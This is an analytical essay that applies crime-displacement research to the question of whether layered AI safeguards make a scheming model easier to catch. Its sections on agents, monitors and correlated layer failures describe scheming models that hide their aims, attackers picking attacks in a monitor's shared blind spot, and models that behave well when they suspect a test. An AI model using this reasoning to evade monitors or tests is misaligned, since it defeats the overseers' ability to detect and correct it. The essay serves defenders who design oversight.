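# Attack displacement, and whether layered defenses make a scheming AI model easier to catch

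## What displacement is and why it matters for AI oversight

In criminology, displacement is a change in the place, time, target, method, type or perpetrator of an offense, caused by a measure against that offense. Suppose a burglar who has always entered a house by the front door finds a new lock on it. The burglar can leave, break a window, or steal a key. Breaking a window makes noise that may alert a neighbor. Entering with a stolen key is quiet, and the owner may not notice that valuables are missing for days. The lock can therefore end the burglary, make it easier to notice, or make it harder to notice, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the lock.

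People who oversee AI systems have a version of this problem. Developers increasingly give AI models long tasks with little supervision, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that no developer can yet promise that such a system will always act as intended. Developers respond by adding safeguards, usually several at once. Each safeguard blocks some ways of doing harm and leaves others open. If added safeguards mostly push attackers toward methods that are easier to detect, even a leaky safeguard is worth having, because it drives attackers toward the other safeguards. If they mostly push attackers toward methods that are harder to detect, an extra safeguard could reduce the number of alarms and leave the defender worse off. The question is which effect is more common, and whether the answer holds for an AI model trying to avoid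 notice.

### Six kinds of displacement, and its reverse

Criminologists sort displacement by what changes. CREST, a British research center on security threats, lists six types, which the burglar can illustrate.

| What changes | Usual name | The burglar after the new lock |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Spatial | Breaks into a house in the next street |
| Time | Temporal | Waits for an afternoon when the owner forgets to lock up |
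| Target | Target | Burgles a shop instead of a home |
| Method | Tactical | Breaks the window or steals the key |
| Type of offense | Functional | Turns to stealing bicycles |
| Perpetrator | Perpetrator | Gives up, and a cleaner who has a key takes the silver |

The fourth row, change of method, bears most directly on layered defenses. The attacker keeps the same goal but pursues it in another way. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022) gives the example of pickpockets who steal discreetly from inattentive people, then begin to stage diversions when a campaign targets them. Under pressure from police patrols, the same pickpockets might switch to shoplifting, which is a change in the type of offense.

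The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for American police, counts only five kinds of displacement. It treats the arrival of new offenders as "replacement" because it defines displacement as the changes offenders make so that they can keep offending. That distinction is reasonable in a study of offenders, but a burgled homeowner suffers the same loss in either case.

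The guide also calls displacement benign when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, and malign when they do more. If a measure prevents a hundred crimes in one district but fifty more occur in the next, there are still fifty fewer crimes overall. The guide's criteria for harm are how serious the new crimes are, how many there are, and whom and where they hit. They leave out whether anyone notices the crimes. This matters little for street crime, because a robbery victim generally knows about the robbery, but an AI agent may alter a few lines of code without anyone knowing. AI overseers therefore need to consider separately how easily people can detect a displaced attack.

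Displacement is hard to observe even with ordinary crime. EUCPN notes that a change of tactics can be minor, that offenders differ, and that crime may move outside the jurisdiction of the police department that displaced it. An evaluator who looks only where a prevention measure was in force will see the drop in crime there but miss any crime that moved elsewhere.

The same evaluator will also miss the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, which is a fall in offenses beyond the places, times or targets that a measure covered. For example, the houses on either side of the one with the new lock may also suffer fewer burglaries. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of crime control benefits*, traced this effect to two processes, deterrence and discouragement. In deterrence, offenders are unsure how far the added risk extends, so they avoid more than they need to. In discouragement, they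 come to believe, with some exaggeration, that the rewards of a crime no longer justify the effort. Both processes depend on offenders misjudging their situation, and an AI attacker may judge its situation differently.

### Layers, and how they fail together

A layer is one safeguard among several that an attack must get through or avoid. Clarke and Weisburd's two processes correspond roughly to two kinds of layer. A cost-imposing layer makes an attack take more effort, skill, time or steps, as a lock does. A detecting layer raises the chance that someone notices the attack, as an alarm does. To compare detecting layers, we need to know each one's detection probability, which is the chance that it catches a given attack at a stated rate of false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because an alarm that rings all day would ring for every burglar, but the owner couldn't use it to tell when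 there was one.

Many safeguards both hinder attacks and make them easier to detect. A lock that takes ten minutes to pick keeps a burglar on the doorstep, in view of the street, for those ten minutes. The neighbors then catch burglars they would otherwise have missed, even without new detection equipment. The hope that layered defenses will make a scheming AI model easier to catch rests largely on this side effect. The obvious problem is that a burglar with a stolen key gets in without the delay.

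Engineers call layering safeguards "defense in depth", and the usual picture of it comes from research on accidents. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared the defensive layers of a hospital or a power plant to slices of Swiss cheese, except that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice covers it. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much protection layering gives for AI. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, they will all fail together one time in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they will fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

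Real layers fall between these extremes. When several of them miss the same attack for a shared reason, the failure is correlated. *Swiss Cheese Model*, an explainer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes how this happens in surgery. A hospital may have three separate checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient, but the rush of an emergency can make all three fail. The technologist mislabels the X-ray, the surgeon first meets the patient in the operating room, and nobody properly marks the site.

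The Swiss cheese model fits deliberate attacks even less well. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, observed that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". An attacker can search for a way through, as a burglar tries the doors of a house, so holes that would rarely line up by chance may line up often. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker designs or adjusts it with the particular defense in mind. The figure of one in ten billion can't be relied on against such an attack, because it assumes that the layers fail independently, and the attacker's choices can undo that independence.

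### Agents, monitors and scheming

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives browsing the internet, writing and running code, and collaborating with other agents as examples of what agents can do. Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. As a layer of defense, a sandbox mainly makes attacks harder, though an escape attempt may also leave detectable traces.

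The main detecting layer is the monitor, a person or program (often another AI model) that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning for signs of harm. AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use AI monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). The reasoning that monitors review is the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, recommends reading this text for signs of an intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that the method misses some misbehavior.

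An AI system's monitorability is how well overseers can catch its misbehavior from its actions, reasoning text and other evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given step.

In practice, developers combine several layers of defense. The layers in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) are all for detection. The system starts with activation probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people who respond. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes both restriction and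 detection. After agents in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests acted against real people, it tightened the agents' internet access, which limits what they can do, and began monitoring the tests as they ran, which makes someone more likely to see what they do.

A scheming model pursues aims its developers do not intend and hides this from them. Scheming in this full sense is a hypothesis about what models might do. An agent that oversteps its task has misbehaved, but it may have misread its instructions or recklessly pursued a permitted goal, without hiding anything. Criminologists can interview burglars about why they chose one house over another, but nobody has a comparable population of known scheming models to study.

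Researchers therefore use stand-ins. An AI control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the model were deliberately working against them, and AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes a growing field that designs and tests safeguards under this assumption. In most of these tests, researchers either instruct a model to attack or tempt it with a goal that is easier to reach by breaking a rule. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) explains that developers also rely on fabricated examples of harmful activity to test monitors, because real ones do not exist before a model is in use.

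Staged tests are an awkward source of evidence about displacement. How an attacker responds to a blocked route depends on how much it wants its goal and how much it minds being noticed. In a staged test, the experimenter has supplied the desire for the goal and possibly the aversion to being noticed. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, adds another difficulty because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

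### Fewer attacks, more attacks caught, less undetected harm

People who call a safeguard effective may mean that it reduces the number of attacks, raises the share of attacks that defenders catch, or reduces undetected harm, which is the harm of an attack multiplied by the chance that it succeeds unnoticed. Displacement is a major reason that a safeguard can improve one of these measures while worsening another.

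For example, suppose a town has a hundred burglaries a year, and neighbors notice thirty of them. Each unnoticed burglary costs the owner $1,000. After the town fits new locks, neighbors notice three-quarters of the burglars who break windows but none of those who use stolen keys. The burglars with keys have plenty of time and take $2,000 each.

| | Burglaries | Share noticed | Undetected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
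| Before the locks | 100 | 30% | $70,000 |
| The 60 clumsiest burglars give up; neighbors notice 6 of the rest | 40 | 15% | $34,000 |
| All switch to windows | 100 | 75% | $25,000 |
| 60 switch to windows, 40 to keys | 100 | 45% | $95,000 |

If the clumsy burglars give up, the share of burglaries noticed falls by half. A police chief who reported only that share would seem to be failing, even though the town was much better off. In the last row, the share rises from 30% to 45%, but the undetected loss rises too. Burglaries through windows raise the share noticed and burglaries with keys raise the undetected loss, but the average doesn't show these effects separately.

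*Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (Nagin, Solow and Lum, 2015) rejects the clearance rate, the share of crimes that end in an arrest, as a measure of how well police prevent crime. The rate covers only the crimes that offenders chose to commit and leaves out every opportunity they passed up because the risk looked too high. In the paper's formal model, crime and the clearance rate can fall together, and the clearance rate can also rise without any fall in crime.

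Figures from tests of AI safeguards have the same weakness. A monitor's catch rate covers only the attacks in the test set. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, covers only the attempts that the testers or their model happened to make. We can't tell from either figure what an attacker would have tried against a different defense, so we can't tell whether a new layer displaced any attacks.

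Of these quantities, undetected harm is the closest to what a defender of an AI system cares about, but it leaves out damage from attacks that people notice too late to stop. It is also the hardest to measure. In a controlled test, researchers know which attacks took place and can count the ones the monitor missed. Once a model is in ordinary use, they have only the alerts, and a month without any could mean that the model attempted nothing or that all its attempts went unnoticed.

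## When an added layer makes the chosen attack easier to detect

What a blocked attacker does next depends on the attacker's other options. Economists and criminologists have long analyzed such choices as ordinary decisions. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offense when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. Becker did not think offenders had to know everything or calculate very quickly to choose this way. In a footnote, Becker added that offenders substitute among offenses, so the risks and penalties of competing offenses also affect how often someone commits a given one.

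Cornish and Clarke (1987) applied this view to displacement in *Understanding Crime Displacement*. They argued that each offense has "choice-structuring properties", such as its payoff, its risk and the skill it takes, which make it attractive to some offenders and useless to others. A blocked offender therefore does not switch to just any crime. According to *Displacement*, a review of the empirical literature, offenders are most likely to switch when other targets are familiar to them or share these properties with the original crime. They may also accept smaller gains. The POP Center's *Step 12* points out that bank robbers have no fixed income they must make up, and would surely commit fewer robberies if robbery became difficult and risky.

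### Choosing among attacks

A simple formula is enough to show how the choice works. Let V be what the attacker gains from an attack, d the attack's detection probability, F the loss that the attacker suffers if caught, and c the effort that the attack takes. The attack is then worth

(1 − d)V − dF − c

to the attacker, who picks the option with the highest score, or does nothing and scores 0. In Becker's own version, offenders keep their gain even when they are punished. Here a caught attacker loses it, which suits attacks that a defender can stop or undo. A higher d therefore hurts the attacker twice, through the lost gain and through the penalty, while a higher F hurts only once.

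A bookkeeper wants to steal from an employer, and getting caught would be as bad for the bookkeeper as losing $100,000. The bookkeeper can approve transfers alone, and so could send $100,000 abroad (A). The bookkeeper could also invent a supplier and submit a long series of false invoices (B), or pad expense claims a little at a time, for $30,000 in all (C). The table gives all amounts in thousands of dollars.

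| Attack | V | d | c | Score if F = 100 | Score if F = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one large transfer | 100 | 5% | 5 | 85 | 82.5 |
| B: many false invoices | 100 | 40% | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| C: small padded claims | 30 | 2% | 10 | 17.4 | 16.4 |

The bookkeeper chooses A. Then the company starts requiring a second signature on every transfer, which closes A completely. The bookkeeper moves to C, and the chance of detection falls from 5% to 2%. If the company had already stopped reimbursing expenses, C would have been unavailable. The bookkeeper would have moved to B instead, and the chance of detection would have risen from 5% to 40%. The second signature's effect on detection therefore depends on whether another defense has already closed C.

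The effect also depends on how much the attacker minds being caught. If B and C are both open, B scores higher than C whenever F is below about 80. A bookkeeper with little to lose (F = 50, for example) would value B at 30 and C at 18.4, and would choose B even though it is easier to detect. One who feared being caught much more would choose C and pad expense claims. If F is 150 and C is unavailable, B scores −10, and the bookkeeper stays honest. So a heavy penalty deters people when every remaining attack is fairly easy to detect, but pushes them toward a well-hidden attack if there is one. This is a concern with scheming models, which by definition hide their aims, though what a model loses by being caught may differ a lot from what a bookkeeper loses.

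The less detectable attack can still be the better outcome for the defender. Assume that the company loses exactly what the bookkeeper gains, and that every unnoticed theft succeeds. The undetected harm of A is then 95% of $100,000, or $95,000. It falls to $60,000 if the bookkeeper switches to B and to $29,400 if the bookkeeper switches to C. The undetected harm of B is about twice that of C, even though B is twenty times as likely to be discovered.

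Richard Bejtlich, a writer on network security, noticed the same thing about computer intrusions. Bejtlich (2009) conceded in *Incident Detection Paradigms* that intruders become harder to detect as they stay for less time and take less data, but added that "both conditions are good for the defense". An intruder who must keep thefts tiny to stay hidden loses most of the benefit of the intrusion. This is reassuring only when the harm grows with the amount taken, because an intruder can do serious damage by copying just one short password.

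### More steps, more chances to be noticed

Many layers leave an attack possible but make it longer. If each step has an independent chance q of being noticed, the chance that someone notices at least one of n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each step has a 2% chance of being discovered, an attack of five steps has a 9.6% chance of discovery and an attack of fifty steps has a 63.6% chance. The bookkeeper's false invoices would reach their 40% chance of discovery after about 25 steps. A lock that keeps a burglar on the doorstep makes him easier to catch for the same reason, but added steps help only if someone is watching them.

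The best-known version of this idea in computer security is the "kill chain". *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) describes well-funded intruders who return repeatedly over years, and divides an intrusion into seven phases. The intruder researches a target, builds a weapon such as a booby-trapped document, delivers it, triggers it, installs a way back in, opens a channel for remote control, and only then steals or damages anything. The intruder has to complete all seven phases, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one.

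For each phase, Hutchins and colleagues listed tools that detect the intruder and tools that deny, disrupt, degrade or deceive. During delivery, for example, an alert employee may notice a suspicious email, while a filter may block it. They also explained that changing methods often fails to hide intruders, because they reuse tools and infrastructure to avoid the expense of rebuilding everything. An intruder may break into a program in a new way that no defender could recognize, but still be recognized by their use of an old control server. To avoid recognition, the intruder would have to change every phase at once.

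Their illustration follows one group through three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit when they study what they caught. In March the group reuses the exploit with a new weapon and new delivery infrastructure. The defenses against those two phases no longer work, but a mitigation elsewhere in the chain stops the attempt. By June the defenders have detection and blocking in place for the second through sixth phases. The group changed its method in response to a layer and got past that layer, but it failed because the defenders already knew the parts it hadn't changed. The example is invented to explain the model, however, and its defenders learn quickly.

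*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) argues that an intruder must hide every trace, because defenders can begin an investigation after finding just one. This was a reply to the common complaint that defenders must protect every machine while an intruder needs only one. As an intrusion spreads to more machines, the chance that someone notices it rises. But Bejtlich added that this depends on how much the defenders can see, which is often outside the security team's control. In the formula, a step that nobody records has a q of zero, so adding such steps does not raise the chance of detection.

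Lohn (2026) modeled these intuitions in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, separating two reasons to stack layers. In a blockade, the defender hopes that at least one layer holds. In a delay strategy, the defender expects every layer to fall eventually but counts on finding the attacker first. If each layer takes time τ to overcome and defenders discover attackers at a constant rate λ, the chance that an attacker gets through n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn). Because this chance depends on the product of λ and τ, a layer that takes a year to break gives no protection if nobody is looking for the attacker, and neither does close monitoring if the attack is instantaneous.

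Lohn also models attackers who learn, so that a layer they have broken once stays broken for them. Each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. With 15 layers that take 20 attempts each on average, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, a single attacker would finish unnoticed about once in two million campaigns. The chance that any of a hundred thousand such attackers would succeed is less than 5%, and doubling the number of layers cuts it to roughly one in a hundred million. These results are very encouraging for weak layers and a weak monitor, but they assume that each attempt gives the monitor a new and independent chance to detect the attacker.

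Lohn notes that attackers often work slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts. In the formula, this caution usually means more steps with a lower risk of discovery on each. Fifty steps with a 2% risk each give a 63.6% chance of discovery, but a hundred steps at 0.2% give only 18%. Extra steps therefore help the defender only if the attacker cannot make each one much safer.

False alarms also limit how much a defender can gain from longer attacks, because a monitor can wrongly flag any step of an honest task. Suppose it flags one harmless step in a thousand. An honest task of fifty steps has about a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and an office that runs a thousand such tasks a day will have about fifty false alarms to check. If the reviewers raise the threshold for an alert to reduce that number, q falls for attackers as well.

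### Layers that miss the same attack

The exposure formula assumes that the chance of noticing each step is independent of whether the monitor noticed the others. But the steps of one attack tend to resemble each other, and a monitor that misses the first may miss the rest for the same reason. Suppose that half of all attacks are of a kind the monitor never recognizes, and that it notices 4% of the steps in the other half. The average is still 2% per step, but the chance of discovering a fifty-step attack, averaged over both kinds, falls from 63.6% to 43.5%. That average can't exceed 50%, however long the attacks are.

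Stacked layers have the same weakness. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But suppose half of each layer's misses come from one kind of attack that none of the layers recognizes. Those attacks make up 5% of the total, and all of them get through. The remaining misses hardly ever coincide, so the combined miss rate is just over 5%, about fifty times the independent figure. Testing each layer on its own would show a 10% miss rate in both cases.

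Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, gives the general rule. If a shared condition that can blind every layer occurs with probability γ, and the layers otherwise fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the layers' other miss rates)

Adding layers shrinks the product toward zero but doesn't change γ. In the example γ is 5%, so a fourth or tenth layer with the same blind spot would be nearly worthless. If γ exceeds the risk a defender will accept, improving individual layers isn't enough, and the defender has to reduce γ itself. Eslamimehr recommends layers that come from different vendors, are trained on different data and examine different kinds of evidence. Layers that share training data or an underlying model tend to fail together.

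The miss rates of two layers and the correlation between their misses determine exactly how often both miss the same attack. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% of attacks when the correlation is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. A defender can estimate the correlation by running the same attacks against both layers and counting how often they miss together, but the estimate holds only for attacks like those tested.

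A layer that looks poor on its own can therefore be the most useful one to add. If one of the three layers with a common blind spot is replaced by a layer that misses 30% of attacks but fails independently of the other two, the combined miss rate drops from 5% to about 1.6%, even though the new layer misses three times as many attacks as the one it replaced. Dung and Mai similarly argue that AI researchers should often prefer an alignment technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions are shared. Their comparison is theoretical and concerns ways to train or design a safe model, so it doesn't measure how often monitors fail together.

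All these figures are for attacks picked at random, but an attacker chooses which attacks to use. In the choice model, attacks in the blind spot have a d of zero. If the attacker knows which attacks these are, and they are as useful to it as the others, it will use only those, and the combined miss rate will be 100% instead of 5%.

OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, makes a related argument against spreading a budget over many layers. A sufficiently capable adversary can get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, a company cannot keep out a state's hackers by installing more ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs. More layers also make a system more complicated, so its designers are more likely to overlook a flaw or an interaction between layers that an attacker can use. OscarD concludes that one very strong layer is sometimes the better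 investment. A commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers add barriers because even one they trust may fail, and that they do not see this as a choice between one good barrier and several bad ones. When layers are cheap, a designer can follow both views, but a designer with a fixed budget has to choose between strengthening one layer and adding others.

### Random checks and hidden ones

An attacker has to find a blind spot before exploiting it, so the defender has a reason to be unpredictable. The theory of inspection games covers how to do this. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to arms control in the 1960s, when analysts asked how an inspector with only a few inspections could catch a country that would plan its cheating around them. The basic answer is to randomize, since a cheater can avoid any inspection it can predict.

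Suppose an auditor can check only one of the bookkeeper's two accounts each month, and always finds a theft from the account under review. The bookkeeper could steal $100,000 from the larger account or $50,000 from the smaller one. Neither theft takes any effort, but a bookkeeper who is caught gets nothing from the theft and loses $100,000. If the auditor always checks the larger account, the bookkeeper can take $50,000 from the smaller one at no risk. If the auditor tosses a coin, stealing from the larger account is worth zero on average, so the bookkeeper does equally well by trying it or by not stealing. The auditor does best by checking the larger account about 57% of the time. Both thefts are then worth about −$14,000 on average, so the bookkeeper has no reason to steal from either account and nothing to gain by switching between them.

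This kind of deterrence needs a penalty. In the choice model, an attack stops being worthwhile once d exceeds (V − c) / (V + F). If the attack takes no effort and would gain 100, a penalty of 900 deters it at a 10% chance of detection, while a penalty of 100 requires a 50% chance. If an attacker who is caught loses only the gain, detection must be certain to deter the attack, so random checks can catch some attacks but cannot discourage them.

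Avenhaus and colleagues also discuss leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Without commitment, an auditor facing an honest bookkeeper would be tempted to save time by skipping the checks, and a bookkeeper who foresaw this would steal. A binding promise to check at fixed odds removes the auditor's temptation. The auditor can publish the odds and still keep each month's draw secret. Random review also covers work that no alarm has flagged, but it doesn't help with a shared blind spot if the reviewer would look at the attack and fail to recognize it.

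Economists have asked a similar question about private precautions against theft. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) compares window bars, which a thief can see from the street, with a safe, which a thief discovers only after breaking in. Both reduce what a thief gets away with. The bars may also send the thief to another house, which Shavell calls the diversion effect, but the safe can't because it isn't visible from outside.

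Hidden precautions can nevertheless deter thieves in general. In Shavell's model, thieves know from experience how well protected houses are on average, and they keep stealing until another break-in isn't worth the effort. If every household buys a safe, the average break-in yields less, so thieves commit fewer of them. But a single household has almost no effect on the average, and its owner pays the full price of a safe while everyone benefits from the deterrence. People acting alone therefore buy fewer safes than they would if they decided together. They may buy too few or too many visible bars, because each owner buys them partly to make the neighbor's house the better target.

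In Hotte and Van Ypersele's model in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, visible protection always harms other people, while hidden protection deters crime generally without making thieves any less likely to choose the protected house. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, which estimated the effects of a hidden car-tracking device, draws the same contrast. Fences and deadbolts may shift crime to people without protection, but thieves cannot tell in advance who has a hidden precaution.

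A homeowner benefits when bars on the window send a thief next door, but a company that runs an AI agent is still harmed if an attack moves to another part of its own system. A visible barrier helps the company only if the attack moves somewhere less harmful or better watched. This suggests using visible barriers to close the worst routes and less conspicuous monitoring on the routes that remain. Hutchins and colleagues include a version of this in their list of defenses, a decoy system called a honeypot, meant to attract intruders who have already got inside.

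### When a layer raises or lowers detectability

Suppose a layer blocks the attacker's favorite attack, and the attacker switches to another with the same gain for the same effort. In the choice model, the replacement must be at least as easy to detect as the original, since otherwise the attacker would have preferred it from the start. A replacement that is harder to detect must therefore offer less gain or take more effort.

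The company was better off when the bookkeeper switched to padding expense claims because padding yields less money. A replacement that takes more work can be worse for the company. Suppose the bookkeeper could also learn to program and alter the payroll software (D), which would yield $120,000 with a 2% chance of detection and take effort worth $60,000. D scores 55.6 and the simple transfer (A) scores 85, so the bookkeeper ignores D as long as A is possible. Once the second signature blocks A, the bookkeeper switches to D. The chance of detection falls from 5% to 2%, and undetected harm rises from $95,000 to $117,600. The same thing happened with the burglars who switched to stolen keys.

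If the replacement attack is harder to detect, undetected harm can rise by at most the extra effort it takes, which is $55,000 in this case. If D raised undetected harm by more than that, it would have scored higher than A, and the bookkeeper would already have been using it. For the same reason, an attacker who barely minds extra effort would have been using D all along, and closing A would make no difference.

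However, the limit holds only if the harm to the defender equals the gain to the attacker, and sabotage can do enormous damage for little gain. The argument also assumes that the attacker knew every option from the beginning. A blocked attacker may search for alternatives and find one better than the original attack in every respect, in which case even the firm result fails.

A layer that leaves the favorite attack open and only adds effort, with no added steps for anyone to watch, has no effect on detection until the attacker gives up on that attack. With B and C as the alternatives, the effort of the simple transfer would have to rise from $5,000 to about $73,000 before the bookkeeper switched. Below that point, the bookkeeper would commit the same thefts and the company would detect the same share of them.

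A monitor on the transfers raises the probability of detecting A, but only up to a point. The next table shows how the result depends on the monitor's catch rate, the bookkeeper's other options, and whether the bookkeeper knows about the monitor. A bookkeeper who doesn't know about it still believes that the chance of detection is 5%.

| Monitor's catch rate on A | Does the bookkeeper know? | Other attacks open | Attack chosen | Detection probability | Undetected harm |
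|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | B, C | A | 30% | $70,000 |
| 40% | Yes | B, C | C | 2% | $29,400 |
| 40% | No | B, C | A | 40% | $60,000 |
| 40% | Yes | B, C, D | D | 2% | $117,600 |
| 40% | No | B, C, D | A | 40% | $60,000 |

In the first two rows, the bookkeeper abandons A when the catch rate reaches about 39%. A small improvement to the monitor at that point cuts the share of thefts detected from 39% to 2%, but it also cuts undetected harm by about half.

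The other rows bear on whether to tell people about a monitor. A secret monitor makes the chosen attack easier to detect, because the bookkeeper doesn't know to avoid it. Compared with keeping the monitor secret, announcing it halves the undetected harm if padded claims are the best alternative, but nearly doubles that harm if the bookkeeper can alter the payroll software. To choose well, the company needs some idea of which attack the bookkeeper would switch to. The effect of secrecy also fades, because potential thieves learn from the thefts the company discovers and eventually behave as if it had announced the monitor.

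## What field studies of crime prevention found

The choice model does not specify how often a blocked offender gives up, goes elsewhere or changes method. Criminologists have looked for displacement in more than a hundred evaluations of locks, cameras, street lighting and police patrols. In most of these, they examined whether a fall in crime in one place came with a rise nearby, not whether the remaining crimes were easier to detect.

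### How often crime moves

The best-known count comes from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), a review of 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach changes the setting of a crime, for example with better locks or lighting, rather than the offender's character. Many evaluators checked for displacement several times, perhaps in two neighboring districts or for three kinds of crime, so the 102 evaluations contained 574 observations. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

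These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently judged whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. For example, a rise in burglary in the next district could reflect displacement or a rise in burglary everywhere.

A count of observations also gives two displaced burglaries the same weight as two hundred. Thirteen of the evaluations included enough data to estimate how much crime had moved. For these, Guerette and Bowers used a quotient:

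change in crime in the neighboring area / change in crime in the treated area

Both changes are measured relative to a control area. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area and rise from 50 to 60 next door, while the control area stays the same. The quotient is 10 / −40, or −0.25, so a quarter of the prevented burglaries moved next door. A quotient below −1 means more burglaries appeared next door than the measure prevented, and a positive quotient means burglary fell in both places. In the 13 evaluations, displacement was on average smaller than the gain, and diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement.

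Guerette and Bowers left out targeted policing. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviews 44 studies of it, most of them American or British. Sixteen had crime counts from before and after the police operation for a treated area, a neighboring area and a control area. Some studies reported several results, so Bowers and colleagues calculated the averages twice, once with the most favorable result from each study and once with the least favorable.

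With the favorable results, crime in the treated areas was about 28% lower than the trend in the control areas would predict, and crime in neighboring areas was about 12% lower. With the unfavorable results, the reductions were about 13% and 4%, and the 4% could easily be chance. Even the unfavorable results showed no displacement on average, but researchers did report some displacement in 39% of the 44 studies.

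Offenders might find it harder to move when the treated area is large, because they have farther to go. In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014) looked at areas larger than the few blocks of a typical crime hot spot. They found 43 studies that compared areas without random assignment, and could combine the results of 20. They report that crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. In an evidence map, 3ie, an organization that promotes evaluation of development programs, rates confidence in both this review and the one by Bowers and colleagues as "low".

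The review summarized by CREST, which includes research published up to March 2021, found that 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, or 55%, found some. This is a share of studies, while Guerette and Bowers' 26% is a share of observations, and that difference is enough to explain the gap, although the two reviews also cover different studies. A study counts as having found displacement if it appeared in any of the places, times or crimes that the researchers checked. If each check has a 26% chance of showing displacement, three independent checks have about a 59% chance of showing it at least once. The evaluations in Guerette and Bowers' review averaged between five and six observations each. *Displacement*, the older review of the empirical literature, also counted whole studies, and 60% of its 55 studies reported some displacement.

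CREST reports that 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure diffusion (91%) found it, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. But researchers may be more inclined to look for diffusion when their data already hint at it. About half of the 44 policing studies that Bowers and colleagues reviewed had no finding on diffusion, mainly because nobody had examined it, while only 7% had no finding on displacement. The 33 studies are therefore probably not typical, and the 91% figure likely overstates how often benefits spread.

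### A study designed to find displacement

Most of these researchers tested whether a measure worked and treated displacement as a side issue. Displacement was the main subject of *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006). Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues chose two small areas in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with heavy street prostitution and another with drug dealing and violence. They marked an inner zone of adjacent blocks around each area and an outer zone beyond it. Police gave neither zone extra attention.

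The researchers chose the two areas so that displacement would be easy to see. Neither area had a physical barrier around it. The surrounding zones had enough crime for a fall to show, but not so much that it would hide a rise. The researchers also preferred crimes that people commit for money, since they assumed these offenders would feel pressure to continue.

*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes the measures police then applied together. In the prostitution area, two full-time officers patrolled, undercover officers arrested clients in seven operations, and workers fenced off a wooded area where prostitution was common. Community groups offered social services and drug treatment. In the drug area, a nine-officer squad worked where only two officers had worked before, prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 violent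 offenders, and police used building codes to pressure landlords and businesses.

The researchers sent trained observers to watch single blocks for 20 minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times, so that the study would not depend on crime reports. Observed prostitution in its target area fell by almost 70% in the first month, from about three incidents per observation to one. It also fell in both surrounding zones, by 38% to 64% after an adjustment for the citywide trend. Visible drug activity fell by 55% in its target area in the first month. It fell by 33% to 80% in the surrounding zones, but it had been so rare there that these declines were not statistically significant at the usual level. The study had no comparison neighborhoods, so its conclusions depend heavily on the citywide adjustment.

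The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested in the two areas. Only three of the prostitutes (9.7%) and six of the drug arrestees (11.8%) said they had moved. Most lived near where they worked and knew people there who could help them, and drug dealers expected violence if they moved onto someone else's territory. Offenders were also unsure where the police operation ended and how long it would last, which fits Clarke and Weisburd's account of deterrence.

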